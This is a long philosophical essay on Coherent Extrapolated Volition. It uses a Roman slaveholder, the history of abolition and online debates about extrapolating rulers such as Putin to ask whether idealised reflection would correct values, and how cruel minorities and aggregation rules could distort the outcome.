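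The best-known ancient argument for natural inferiority comes from the Greek philosopher Aristotle. In Book I of the *Politics*, he says that some people can follow reason in others but do not have it themselves, and that they are better off with a master. He mentions opponents who think that only convention separates slave from free, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force. He also admits that slaves and free people often lack the different bodies nature intends for them, and that war can enslave people who are not slaves by nature.

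If Lucius believes this, more knowledge would correct him. An AI could show him what his slaves think and plan, and how their children would turn out if they were educated like his own. Better thinking would also help, because he probably trusts a slave to manage the farm while telling himself that slaves can't manage their own lives. He is unlikely to have a second-order wish to protect the belief, since few people want their opinion of others to rest on a mistake. The species, individual and society views all predict that he would give up this reason for slavery, wherever he learned it.

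But this changes Roman minds less than it might seem. Romans freed many slaves, who often became citizens, and they employed slaves as doctors and teachers. Roman lawyers did not base slavery on inferiority. The jurist Florentinus defined it as an institution of the law of nations that subjects one person to another's ownership "contrary to nature", and Ulpian wrote that all human beings are equal under natural law. Both men already knew what Lucius had to learn, but they saw no contradiction in accepting slavery as valid law.

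Seneca, a Stoic philosopher and a very rich slaveholder, went further in his Letter 47. He answers an imagined critic who says "they are slaves" by calling them human beings and humble friends. He reminds his reader that slaves have the same origins and breathe the same air as their masters, and that bad luck could make anyone a slave. He tells masters to treat their inferiors as they would want a superior to treat them, but he does not recommend emancipation.

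The rule in Seneca's letter could also require masters to free their slaves, since a master who imagined being a slave would want his owner to free him. Seneca could reply that the rule is about treatment within a rank and does not abolish ranks, or that slavery of the body matters much less than slavery to greed or fear, which he thinks afflicts most free people. The second reply rests on the Stoic belief that only virtue is truly good. Living as a slave in a mine might persuade him to give up that belief, but Sobel and Rosati doubt that we can neutrally settle questions like whether the experience would inform him or merely break his commitment to it.

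### Necessity and profit

Bernard Williams argues in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that Aristotle was unusual in trying to show that slavery was just. In his account, most Greeks thought it was necessary. They knew that enslavement was a disaster that could happen to anyone, but they couldn't imagine their way of life without slaves, so they hardly asked whether the institution was just. Aristotle remarks that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

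Williams describes Greeks, but something similar happened in Rome in AD 61. A slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city, and an old custom required the execution of every slave in the household, about 400 people. According to the historian Tacitus, crowds gathered to protect them because so many were innocent. The jurist Gaius Cassius told the Senate that masters could be safe among their slaves only through fear. He granted that making a great example of people always involves some injustice to individuals, but thought the public benefit made up for it. The Senate agreed, and Nero lined the road with soldiers so the executions could go ahead.

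If Lucius agrees with Cassius, he already has a sense of injustice that counts against slavery, but his belief that slavery is necessary overrides it. More knowledge could change that belief. He could learn that large, rich societies have managed with free labour, and an AI powerful enough to carry out CEV could supply Aristotle's self-weaving shuttles. This is the best case for convergence, because Lucius would be applying a standard he has always had. It's also the best case for the species view, whose defenders can treat the crowd's reaction as part of human nature and Cassius's argument as a local response to a local danger. Defenders of the other two views can accept this about Lucius, but would add that losing an excuse for slavery doesn't give someone a reason to oppose it. If he never cared about the innocent 400, he might learn that slavery was unnecessary and still like it.

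Profit is a simpler motive, and more knowledge may strengthen it. If an AI taught Lucius accounting, he would learn which slaves earned him most. Whether he would want to profit at their expense depends partly on his second-order wishes. Romans often condemned greed, and if Lucius hopes to be less greedy, his volition might leave out the profit, as Fred's leaves out the murder. But he may think of greed as wanting more than one's share, and regard the farm's income as his share. On the individual view, the AI would have to accept this belief if it survived correction. On the species view, the general human idea of fairness would eventually count against his claim to the income. On the society view, his idea of a fair share would still be partly shaped by Roman society.

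One commenter on Soares's essay argues that differences between people's selfish wishes matter little because the universe is so large. Those wishes are mostly about people's own lives, so the AI can let them live differently. That may be right for Lucius the farmer. If he only wants comfort and a good income, he could have them without anybody's forced labour.

We could therefore learn something about the slaveholder's motives if an AI gave him forty machines that did everything his slaves did and felt nothing. If he were satisfied, he wanted the work done. If he complained that nobody was beneath him any more, he wanted people to be subordinate to him, which no amount of wealth can provide without a victim.

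### Rank and honour

Honour is the hardest of these motives to extrapolate, because it may not rest on a mistake. *Fireside Friday, March 29, 2024 (On Roman Values)* (2024), a post on a history blog, describes most Roman virtues as constraints on *virtus*, the drive to do great deeds. A sense of shame was supposed to keep a man from terrible deeds by making him fear what his peers would think. The post calls Rome a "horizontal" honour culture, where what counts is standing among equals.

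Honour of this kind doesn't obviously require slavery. If Lucius's peers came to despise slaveholding, shame would push him to free his slaves. Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that changing ideas of honour helped to end several cruel practices, including Atlantic slavery. But Lucius's peers also watch one another, so shame will make the minority conform to the majority's view of slaveholders, as in the model of majority rule. If most of them respect slaveholders, extrapolating Lucius together with his friends could make him more attached to slavery than extrapolating him alone.

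Orlando Patterson gives a less hopeful account of honour in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). In the many slaveholding societies he compares, the slave has no honour, and the master gains honour from the slave's degradation. If Lucius values this kind of honour, telling him about the slave's suffering won't correct an error, because he already knows about the humiliation and it is part of what he wants.

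He might still have a second-order wish that undermines it. Perhaps he thinks a great man shouldn't need to humiliate anyone, and would be ashamed to learn how much he depends on doing so. Or he might want respect for rank to be exempt from argument, as Marta wants for her family, because he has seen what happens to Greeks who argue about everything. Both are psychologically possible, and this is where the three views disagree most clearly about him.

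A defender of the species view would predict that the extrapolation removes slavery in either case. The human template may include a wish for status, but Rome taught Lucius to satisfy it by owning people, and the template also includes the capacity to put himself in a slave's place. This is plausible, but a wish to dominate may be as widespread as the ability to sympathise, so the defender still has to show that sympathy would win. On the individual view, the outcome depends on what Lucius wants his reflection to protect. On the society view, men who wanted to protect rank were probably much more common in Rome than in a modern democracy, because Roman families and schools taught them to want this.

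Even if every slaveholder kept his values, Rome's CEV would not simply be theirs. If the AI extrapolated the slaves too, it might find less opposition to slavery than we would expect, since freed slaves often bought slaves of their own, but nearly everyone in Rome would object to being enslaved. The slaves' wishes could prevent the AI from supporting slavery, but the masters' wishes could also prevent it from freeing anyone. If the AI did nothing as a result, the slaves would remain slaves. Most of us would consider that outcome monstrous, and it could happen without anyone rigging the process.

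### Whether argument ended slavery

The strongest historical evidence that reflection turns people against slavery is that nearly every country eventually outlawed it, but the strength of that evidence depends on why they did so. *Value evolution*, an essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, claims that values change by becoming more adaptive, not through reflection, and that people adopt a supposed moral advance when it starts to benefit those in power.

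British abolition doesn't fit this well. The historian Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still valuable when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. When Parliament later ended slavery in most of the empire, it paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. Economic advantage might explain some of the votes, but it is hard to see the whole policy as a way to make powerful people richer.

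Good arguments may not have been enough, though. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown shows that many people in Britain thought slavery was wrong long before there was a movement against it, but did nothing. He argues that the American Revolution changed this by making the virtue of the empire a political issue, so that campaigning against the slave trade became a way to gain moral prestige. The war also separated Britain from many of its slaveholding colonists, who might otherwise have helped the Caribbean planters block reform.

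William MacAskill draws on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition may not have been inevitable, and that a world with our technology could still have had widespread slavery. This is a reason to doubt that moral progress will happen by itself. It is weaker evidence about CEV than it seems, because in Brown's account the campaign depended on political accidents, while the opinion that slavery was wrong was already common. An AI extrapolating the British of 1750 would try to work out what they would want after reflection, and many of them had already come close to opposing slavery without a revolution.

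In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that power distorts the moral reasoning of those who hold it. Slaveholders heard the arguments against slavery and found answers to them. In her account, contention changed minds. Petitions, boycotts and resistance by the slaves themselves made it harder for powerful people to ignore the claims against them. Emancipation then served as an experiment, showing that freed black people and their former owners could live in one society without the catastrophe that defenders of slavery had predicted.

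If Anderson is right, giving Lucius a library and a thousand years alone would be a poor way to extrapolate him. He would need to grow up further together with people who could contradict him without being whipped for it. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this. But in the discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter worries that simulated people would coerce one another as real people do, and that any rule defining and preventing coercion would express values that someone might strongly reject, as Lucius would. Leaving his authority over the slaves intact would preserve the distortion Anderson describes, but removing it would mean taking a position on slavery before he began to reflect.

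Religion complicates the evidence further. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in the eastern Roman Empire, argued that nobody could set a price on a creature made in God's image, and that God himself would not enslave what he had made free. So at least one person shaped by Roman slave society rejected slavery on principle. Quakers also relied on religious convictions when they turned against slavery in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. If those convictions are false, an AI that corrected people's factual beliefs would remove their premises for opposing slavery. They might find secular premises instead, as many people have, but correcting beliefs could weaken opposition to slavery before it weakens support for it.

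The conquest problem partly applies to the end of slavery elsewhere. Britain used its navy and treaties to press other states to stop trading slaves, and colonial governments imposed abolition on peoples who had not asked for it.

### America in 1800

Yudkowsky himself uses the example of a slaveholding society when he asks whether programmers should look at the extrapolated outcome before they irrevocably start the AI. If they look, they might stop it, and he questions whether the past should "have a veto over the future."

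He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that federal law had made every state accept a few white people's opinion on whether blacks were people, instead of letting the whites in each state vote. Even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He says *The Matrix* and scantily clad dancers on MTV would also shock them.

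The abolitionists in the example accept that slavery is wrong. When they learn that abolition will lead to a society they find disgusting, they consider giving up that premise rather than accepting the conclusion. Marta did the same with the argument about strangers. If the abolitionists were the programmers and had a veto, they might use it to stop the future their own principle led to.

Yudkowsky thinks that something about humanity's distant future is guaranteed to horrify us, because things will get better. Horror at a future therefore doesn't prove that it is bad. It isn't evidence that the future is good either, since Americans of 1800 would also have been horrified by a future in which slavery had spread to every race and every state. They would need some way other than the strength of their reactions to tell which ones to trust.

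Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and return a single yes or no. Americans choosing a judge in 1800 would have applied their own idea of broad-mindedness, and might have picked a man who opposed slavery and thought that free black people should move to Africa. Such a judge would protect them from obvious disasters, such as everybody's death, but could easily reject what we regard as the better outcome. Without a judge, they would have to trust a procedure whose mistakes they couldn't recognise. Yudkowsky leaves the decision about whether to have a judge to a future theory of how to verify an AI. His general rule is that you shouldn't trust anything until you see that it works better than you do. The Americans of 1800 would have had trouble applying this rule to moral judgment, because they would have had to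 decide what "better" meant using the judgment they were trying to improve.

His example also assumes that the path from 1800 to 2000 was mostly an improvement. Most of us agree, but the fact that earlier values look steadily worse to us the further back we go is not good evidence for it. Another of Soares's commenters points out that past morality would seem to approach ours even if it had moved at random. Suppose that a society's values $X_t$ take an independent random step in each period, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared distance between its values at time $t$ and its values now, at time $T$, is

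$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X_T - X_t)^2\right] = \sigma^2 (T - t)$$

This shrinks steadily as $t$ gets closer to the present. Observers at the end of any such walk would judge Rome worse than the America of 1800, and the America of 1800 worse than that of 1950, even if the walk ended in universal slavery. To claim progress, we need reasons to think the later views are better, such as that people left behind false beliefs and distorted reasoning.

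### The charge of rigging

If the designers of an extrapolator had tested it on Rome, it would be easy to confirm the suspicion that they had built motivated reasoning into it. They might model Roman minds, run the procedure, and adjust it whenever the simulated Romans kept their slaves. After enough adjustments, the procedure would turn every Roman into a modern liberal, and the designers could no longer cite this result as evidence that reflection leads to modern liberal views.

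Yudkowsky objects to this sort of adjustment. He says that anyone who tampers with CEV just to make it come out right may as well abandon it. He discusses a design that extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred. The designer's judgment that compassion is the positive one came from a human mind, he argues, so he would rather extrapolate people's ability to make that judgment than build in the answer. He also warns imaginary al-Qaeda programmers against checking that humanity has followed the way of Islam, and a liberal who checks that it has followed the way of liberalism is doing the same thing.

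Getting the same answer from every society does not prove the charge, however, since a good procedure for correcting arithmetic would also give modern answers to Roman sums. The charge depends on whether the procedure changes Lucius's mind with considerations he could recognise as relevant. *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)* (2023), another post on the same history blog, describes a way of judging the past that uses such considerations. Its author accepted value frameworks he disagreed with to show that Sparta fell short even by those, and he judged the Roman general Sulla by Roman standards. An extrapolation would be similar if it changed Lucius's mind through facts about his slaves' abilities, or through the observation that he resents in his own superiors what he does to his inferiors. One that simply lowered the weight he gives to rank would impose someone else's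 values, even if this were described as thinking better.

Criticism from within a society can use only the standards that society already has. Romans could condemn Sulla by their own standards, but most of those standards permitted slavery. A critic could cite Florentinus's definition of slavery as contrary to nature, but a Roman lawyer could answer that human law departs from nature in many respects.

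Another participant in the thread under Soares's essay says no extrapolation procedure is neutral, because our standards for choosing a good one are themselves preferences. The participant doesn't consider this a great problem and thinks we should just admit it. The commenter who had argued from the size of the universe replied that "neutral" could mean free of values, which CEV obviously isn't, or non-arbitrary from a human point of view. On the second meaning, the commenter considers it an empirical question how many arbitrary choices CEV needs, and guesses that high-stakes questions need few or none. The commenter expects people to largely converge on whether it is bad to enslave people against their will, even though they may never agree about ice cream.

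A thought experiment would help to separate the possibilities. Let careful Romans write a procedure $E_R$ and careful modern designers write $E_M$, each according to their own idea of good reflection. Then run both procedures on Roman minds $m_R$ and on modern minds $m_M$:

| | Roman minds | Modern minds |
|---|---|---|
| Roman procedure | $E_R(m_R)$ | $E_R(m_M)$ |
| Modern procedure | $E_M(m_R)$ | $E_M(m_M)$ |

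If all four results reject slavery, they support independence by convergence, at least for this question. If the Roman procedure keeps slavery for both populations and the modern one rejects it for both, the answer depends on who designed the procedure and hardly at all on whose minds it extrapolates. The charge of rigging would then have some force, although the modern procedure might simply be better, as modern medicine is. If both procedures keep slavery for Romans and reject it for us, the difference comes from the extrapolation base, as the individual and society views allow. Judging by the evidence from Seneca and the jurists, the Roman procedure would probably reject the belief that slaves are naturally inferior and much of the belief that slavery is necessary. Its effect on ideas of honour is much harder to guess, since its designers would be men whom other Romans honoured.

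Nobody can run this experiment, but designers could at least check whether CEV's results contradict their own moral views, as the results of a sound procedure sometimes should. Yudkowsky expected that, under CEV, practices that seemed harmless to him and his readers would turn out to be wrong. A designer who found that the results matched all of his existing opinions would have reason to look for a mistake.

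### What this implies for people alive today

We are in Lucius's position on anything our descendants will rightly condemn. If extrapolation would have led him to give up the values of Rome, it will probably lead us to give up the worst of ours, and it matters less that an AI would start from present-day minds. If it would have left his respect for rank in place, some equally bad value of ours could survive, and nearly everyone would agree with it.

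A commenter on Soares's essay asks what we would say if humanity decided, after a thousand years of careful philosophical debate, that eating babies was a great idea. We could conclude that those people are wiser than we are, or that their debate had gone wrong. Most of us would conclude that it had gone wrong, and with good reason, because we are far more confident that eating babies is wrong than we are in any method of reflection. But Lucius could reject a future without masters on the same grounds. We think his confidence would be misplaced, but he would have no easy way to find that out.

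The differences among his motives suggest which modern values extrapolation might correct. Many people defend prisons, or killing animals for food, as regrettable but unavoidable. This resembles the necessity that Williams describes, and extrapolation has a good chance of changing their minds once there are alternatives. It should change their minds even more easily about practices that rest on a factual mistake. The greater worry is values that people hold for their own sake and would want to shield from argument. Many people today think that human beings simply matter more than other animals, or that their compatriots matter more to them than foreigners do. They may be right, but if they are wrong in the way that Lucius was wrong about rank, an extrapolation that left those values untouched would look to them like a success.

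## Cruel individuals and the question of who is counted

An AI that extrapolated the volition of everyone in Rome would at least have to weigh Lucius's wishes against those of his slaves. A superintelligent AI controlled by one ruler might extrapolate only that ruler's volition. On the species view, this should do no harm, because a normal sinner's brain would give the same answer as a saint's. On the individual view, it could be a catastrophe, and the risk depends on how many people would still be cruel after reflection.

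### Extrapolating one ruler

In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, posted in April 2026, Habryka considers what Putin would do with the world if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to defend his position, and could make himself wiser and learn any fact he liked. Habryka thinks Putin has done terrible things, but guesses that the vast majority of people, including those we would call bad, would end up wanting a world full of happy beings with recognisably human interests.

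Habryka argues in part that a dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would prefer. If an AI made him secure, he could stop. He might still enjoy admiration, but his admirers don't have to suffer to admire him. Habryka adds that Putin has friends, and almost certainly people he loves and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. The contest for power also selects mainly for competence, so Habryka guesses that Putin is more evil than about 90 percent of people, which still leaves hundreds of millions who are worse.

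Habryka claims that Putin's extrapolated values would be better than those of a random non-human mammal or a present-day chatbot left to itself, and better than an empty universe. This doesn't commit him to the species view, because he also says that humans may diverge radically from one another as they reflect, and that he would much rather have an AI extrapolate him than Putin.

The most serious worry is that a ruler would use his power to make people suffer. Habryka accepts that a ruler who hates Bob might torture him on Earth forever, but the rest of the universe could still flourish. The suffering would outweigh that flourishing only if the ruler wanted enormous numbers of new victims, and Habryka thinks few people hate in that way. A ruler might also create people for other purposes, such as to worship him or to form armies for him to defeat. Habryka compares them to cattle. The ideal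 cow for producing meat would be a mass of muscle and fat with no mind, and he expects the ideal worshipper to have lost most of the capacity to suffer too.

One commenter noticed that this argument treats good and bad wishes differently. If a ruler who wants submissive subjects would settle for hollow ones, a ruler who wants happy subjects might too. Habryka's argument requires the ruler to care about the full complexity of other people's happiness but not of their misery. He could reply that love is usually for real people, so a father wants his daughter to be happy and not just to look happy, but someone who wants revenge on Bob also wants the real Bob to suffer.

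### Cruelty that nobody needs

Thane Ruthenis, another participant, objected that plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that terrorising someone gives them a pleasure that admiration doesn't. Ruthenis also gave the example of a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. The zealot may have begun by believing that God wants this, but it could have become part of his own idea of a just world, in which case he would still want it after losing his faith. Someone else added that a person with a superintelligent AI would more or less be a god, so the zealot could keep his belief that gods may send people to hell and do it himself.

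Habryka replied that people with intact minds give up false beliefs that matter, because true beliefs are so useful. This argument applies to the zealot who is only following God's orders, but not to Ruthenis's zealot, who no longer needs the false belief.

Kaj Sotala described a man whose hatred nothing satisfies. He tortures Bob as much as possible, is furious that Bob isn't suffering more, and makes copies of Bob because that is the only way left to hurt him further. Habryka thought this sounded like a dysfunctional loop that the man would not endorse on reflection. Sotala agreed that some people would be glad to lose such a hatred, but thought others would protect it, because losing it would mean less pain for Bob. On the individual view, extrapolation has to follow the man's second-order wish, just as it followed Marta's.

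A selfish ruler could create a bad future without being a sadist. Ruthenis imagined one who doesn't want a large, flourishing civilisation. He stores most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life, and keeps a small population around him that lives and dies at his whim. Little happiness elsewhere would then offset the terror. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children, and wants those children to have children, which would fill the universe in time. That seems right about most people, but a ruler who wanted grandchildren might still prefer to stop at a number he could control.

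Another objection is that a ruler might not reflect at all. Zach Stein-Perlman had no strong view, but suggested that Putin might never change his mind on anything crucial, since people dislike doing so and might ignore an AI that contradicted them. Habryka pointed out that Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have centuries to acquire more of it. But a man can become more intelligent without reconsidering what he wants. The objection applies mainly to giving a ruler an obedient AI, since under CEV the AI would model his reflection whether or not he wanted to reflect. It would also apply to CEV if his wishes about extrapolation governed the process and he wished not to reflect.

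### How rare such people would have to be

Treat an empty universe as worth zero. Let $G$ be the value of a good future, $-B$ the value of a cruel one, and $p$ the chance that a given person would choose the cruel one after reflection. Extrapolating that person is better than an empty universe if

$$(1-p)\,G - pB > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p < \frac{G}{G+B}$$

If the cruel future is as bad as the good one is good, the gamble is worth taking whenever $p$ is below one half. If it is a hundred times as bad, $p$ must be below 1 in 101. Habryka put his confidence about Putin at more than 90 percent. With $p$ at 10 percent, the gamble is worth taking only if the cruel future is less than nine times as bad as the good one is good. One participant would rather have no future than a paradise in which one person suffers the longest torture physically possible. Someone with those values would refuse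 the gamble at almost any $p$.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply posted in May 2026, very roughly estimates that between 5 and 50 percent of people are "CEV-monsters", who would go on hurting others even if they felt perfectly secure. It adds a "CEV-insane" group, whose members would destroy what the rest of us value without any malice. One might believe that death gives life meaning and make everybody mortal, and another might decide that all life is suffering and end all life. They resemble Street's coherent eccentrics, except that some real people hold their beliefs. So even if cruelty were very rare, giving the future to one kind person would still be risky.

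Some readers thought the estimate much too high. One guessed that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy once nothing threatens them, and raised the figure to about 10 percent for those who reach the top, because psychopaths seek power. Another distinguished wanting revenge on particular enemies from wanting an amount of suffering that grows with the population. This reader doubted that the desire for revenge was fairly common but allowed that it might be, and thought it would not affect most of the universe. The reader estimated that under 5 percent of people have the other desire.

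All of these figures are guesses. The reader who suggested 1 percent had also looked at hereditary rulers who lived under little pressure, and thought about half of them ruled fairly well, while the rest fell under the influence of their nobles and ignored the commoners. That is slightly encouraging, but someone pointed out that people have long excused kings by blaming their advisers. The comparison is also imperfect, because these kings grew up at court and had no superintelligence to tell them what their nobles were hiding.

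The May reply argues that monsters are probably more common among the powerful, since anyone who rises has many chances to gain by hurting people. One reader objected that being willing to hurt people is different from enjoying it. Baseball players have to run, but a person who mainly loves running would do better in another sport. Similarly, a politician who enjoys his rivals' pain may waste effort on causing it and get a bad reputation. If so, competition for power selects for callousness more than sadism. Ruthenis also thought rulers are mainly callous. A callous ruler wouldn't build a hell for its own sake, but he might allow one if it were useful to him.

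Another commenter on Habryka's essay doubted that we can separate a ruler's competence from his character, and argued that Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup. Removing the threat of a coup would still leave Stalin paranoid, and whether he would calm down depends on how much he had come to value suspicion and harshness for their own sake.

The May reply's example of this is Hitler. If he learned economics and sociology first, he might discover that the Jews had not caused what he blamed on them, and his hatred would lose its basis. But if he gained control over his own mind before learning this, he might make the hatred permanent. One reader answered that this would be irrational, because Hitler would be turning a means into an end. The reply's author thought that Hitler might also have enjoyed feeling superior, and that correcting his economics would not remove that enjoyment.

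Another reader pointed out that CEV should consider every order and treat any differences in the results as spread. This would help if the AI were extrapolating all of humanity, because other people's volitions could settle the matter or the AI could hold back. If it were extrapolating Hitler alone, nobody else's volition would count, and holding back would leave the decision to the Hitler who exists now.

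Habryka's conclusion that a randomly chosen person would produce a good world requires only that most people would be decent after reflection. This is a much weaker assumption than a shared human nature, because decent people can want very different worlds. The species view makes the stronger claim that it doesn't matter which normal person the AI extrapolates, so a single normal person who stayed cruel after correct reflection would refute it. Habryka does rely on human nature when he prefers Putin to a dog or a chatbot, since he expects almost any human to value things like friendship and good stories. But people who share those values can still disagree about whether their enemies should suffer.

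### When the kinder people are a minority

Extrapolating more people gives some protection against the rare cruel person. If 5 percent of people would stay cruel, an AI that extrapolated one person at random would pick a cruel one 5 percent of the time, but a random group of a hundred would almost never have a cruel majority. Larger groups make things worse if most people are unkind. If 80 percent are unkind, a person picked at random has a one in five chance of being kind, while a group of a hundred will almost certainly have an unkind majority.

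In 2004, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20 percent of humanity were nice, cared about being nice, or would become nice when the AI extrapolated them. He called it a real possibility, under CEV as he understood it, that the other 80 percent would outvote them.

How bad this would be depends on what the majority wants. Eighty percent of people could be selfish without their wishes reinforcing each other, because each wants things for himself. The May reply gives this as one reason to extrapolate a group rather than one person. The kind members might choose something good for everybody, and the selfish ones might not object as long as they were left alone. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules also made it easier to block a plan than to create one, so a determined 20 percent could probably stop the majority from building something horrible. That minority would find it much harder to get the AI to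 end a horrible practice that already existed.

The danger is greatest if the majority agrees on something the minority finds intolerable. In a discussion of *Some biases and selection effects in AI risk discourse*, a commenter writes that they would find many people's utopias pretty ugly, and suspects that under majority rule only competition between those utopias would prevent a dystopia. That protection would disappear if one of the ugly utopias became popular.

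If the AI extrapolates only a template of the species, the 80 percent can't outvote anyone, because there is only one volition, no matter how many people have filled in the template selfishly. Yudkowsky's fallback of extrapolating a generic human would avoid the vote in the same way. But if the template came out selfish after correction, there would be no kinder minority to block it.

Programmers might instead try to pick out the kind 20 percent beforehand. Some people have suggested extrapolating only a distinguished group, such as the winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes. But the prizes reward discoveries, and there is little reason to think that great scientists are unusually good people. Extrapolation is also meant to make everyone think better, so the laureates' intelligence would be less of an advantage. A small group of similar people could also share a mistake that a larger group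 would correct. Yudkowsky objected partly on moral grounds, asking whether programmers wouldn't be ashamed to have meddled "because you didn't trust your fellows".

### One spoiler among a hundred

The way an AI combines volitions can also give a cruel minority influence far out of proportion to its size. Thomas Cederborg found an example, which he describes in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. In this version, based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a delegate for each extrapolated person negotiates in a kind of parliament. The delegates know that if they fail to agree, the AI will pick one person at random and let that person decide everything, a rule called the random-dictator baseline.

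Suppose there are 100 people. Ninety-nine of them would each use the power to create a future worth $+1$ to everyone in that group. The last, a spoiler, would create a hell worth $-100$ to each of the others. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

An ordinary delegate should therefore prefer an empty future, worth zero, to the lottery. The spoiler could demand nearly all the resources in the universe in return for not hurting anyone, and the other 99 would do better to accept than to let the talks fail. If his hell were worth $-1{,}000$, the lottery would be worth $-9.01$ to each of them, and he could make them accept considerable actual suffering. He might not get everything he asked for, since he would probably lose the lottery too, but his bargaining power increases with the cruelty of what he wants.

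The spoiler really wants the others to suffer, and the AI has extrapolated him correctly. If he were only threatening a hell to get a better deal, the designers could try to make the delegates ignore threats.

In a 2023 note on the Arbital page on CEV, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use the random-dictator baseline. He also said that anyone who could not be relied on to notice the problem, possibly including himself, could not be relied on to build CEV.

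Designers could instead have the AI do nothing if the talks fail. An ordinary person would then expect to be no worse off than without the AI, and would have no reason to make concessions to the spoiler. But if the AI may act only when nobody would be worse off than without it, one person can block every action. A man might think it an outrage for any powerful being to leave heretics unpunished. He would consider the existence of an AI that spared them worse than having no AI, while the heretics would consider being punished worse than having no AI. No action would satisfy them all, so the AI could not act even to cure a disease.

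Yudkowsky's 2004 rules avoid both problems, at least in principle, because they don't include a lottery and they let a strong enough agreement outweigh a lone objector. So Cederborg's example counts against one choice of $A$, but doesn't show that feeding individual minds into $E$ is a mistake. However, Cederborg's January 2025 post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that several proposals share a flaw that comes from the basic idea of an AI that does what a group wants. A group's wishes can include hurting one of its members, and that member may have no more say over those wishes than anyone else.

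One remedy would be to give each person extra influence over wishes that concern him. The spoiler could then do as he liked with himself, but he would need other people's consent to torment them. This resembles ordinary ideas about rights, but it would require the designers to decide what concerns whom, and they would disagree about cases such as parents and children, or a ruler and his subjects. Unless extrapolated people had already agreed on this, the designers would be building a moral principle of their own into the initial procedure.

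### Infants, the dead and animals

Every method of combining volitions needs a list of whose volitions to combine. Arbital's list, all the people who currently exist, doesn't settle every case.

Infants are a problem for the individual view because few of an infant's wishes are particular to that infant. One commenter on Habryka's essay says that extrapolating a baby or an animal leaves most of the important details up to whoever does the extrapolating. An AI could fill in those details by assuming a normal human childhood, but it would then be using a standard taken from the species, and it would also have to choose a culture for the child to grow up in.

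Brain damage raises a similar problem for adults. Suppose a gentle man loses his concern for others after a head injury. If the AI extrapolates from his present brain, his extrapolated self may want a much crueller world than it would have a year earlier. The AI could repair the injury first. He would have wanted that before the injury, though he might not want it now. Someone who had never felt concern for others would have no earlier, caring self to consult. To treat that person as damaged, the AI would need an idea of how a human mind ought to work.

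Almost none of the dead left a brain to scan, so the AI would have to reconstruct most of them from letters, tools and bones. By common estimates, more than 100 billion people have lived and died, compared with about 8 billion alive today. If everyone counted equally, including Lucius and his slaves, the living would make up about 7 percent of the total. Someone who thinks it arrogant to let one generation decide the whole future might welcome this, but the result would depend heavily on minds the AI had mostly guessed at.

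Future people are difficult to count because the AI's actions determine who they will be. If it counted everyone who would ever live, it could satisfy their volitions by creating a population that was easy to please. It would also have to know which future to create before it knew whose wishes to consult.

A common reply to worries about who is left off the list is that the AI can look after someone without counting them. Parents care about their babies, and many people care about animals and future generations. If extrapolated humanity wanted to extend the list, the initial dynamic could do so. This is a good answer for babies, because almost everyone cares about them. It is less reassuring for chickens, because people might still want to eat them after extrapolation.

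The answer would also justify counting very few people. If we could rely on those who are counted to look after everybody else, the AI could extrapolate only its programmers, or only Putin. Anyone who wants to count more people because a small group might be cruel should also worry about how the larger group would treat those outside it.

### Motives to change the list

On the individual view, the date matters too. Roughly 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, so a one-year delay would change the list by nearly 200 million people, and it would change the minds of those who remained on it. These changes might hardly affect what humanity agrees about, but they would give people a reason to make larger ones deliberately.

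One of Yudkowsky's aims in 2004 was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. Including everybody removes the motive to fight over who writes it, but leaves a motive to change who "everybody" is. A government that expected an AI to extrapolate everyone could encourage its supporters to have more children, or teach lessons in its schools that it hoped would survive reflection. If people could copy their minds onto computers, a man who made 8 billion copies of himself would have half the world's volitions, unless the designers had already decided how to count copies.

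Extrapolation might correct for a government's lies. Someone who had been lied to would probably want the AI to disregard what the lies had taught her, and the AI would follow that wish. But if a regime killed its opponents before the AI extrapolated anyone's volition, their volitions would be missing however well the AI extrapolated those of the survivors. The survivors might want the dead included, but not if the regime had left only its supporters alive.

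Designers could choose a date in the past, before anyone had thought of influencing the result. The AI would then have to reconstruct people as they were on that date and would exclude anyone born since. A secret date would be easier to use, but people who didn't know it might try to influence the population all the time, and someone would have to keep the secret.

Habryka gives a different kind of reason for counting many people, and it can be a strong one even if almost anyone's extrapolated volition would be fine. He opposes letting whoever builds the first superintelligence extrapolate only himself, because that would reward people for racing ahead and endangering everybody else. He suggests that it might even be right to commit ourselves in advance to destroying the future rather than handing it to whoever took the worst risks to get it.

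### Whether a species template avoids the choice

The species view is less open to manipulation than the individual view because it removes most of these motives. If the AI needs only the shared human template, extra children, extra copies and murdered opponents don't change the result. Including babies or the dead on the list also makes no difference, since the AI would learn about the template from normal adults and then apply its principles to everyone.

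But scientists would still have to decide which minds are normal, and cruel people make that difficult. Suppose 1 percent of adults feel no concern for anyone else. The template will include concern for others if the scientists treat these adults as damaged, but it may not if they treat them as part of normal human variation. Their rarity doesn't prove that they are damaged, because extraordinary kindness is rare too. Habryka restricts one of his claims to "humans with intact minds", and the species view relies on a similar qualification when it refers to every normal member of *Homo sapiens*.

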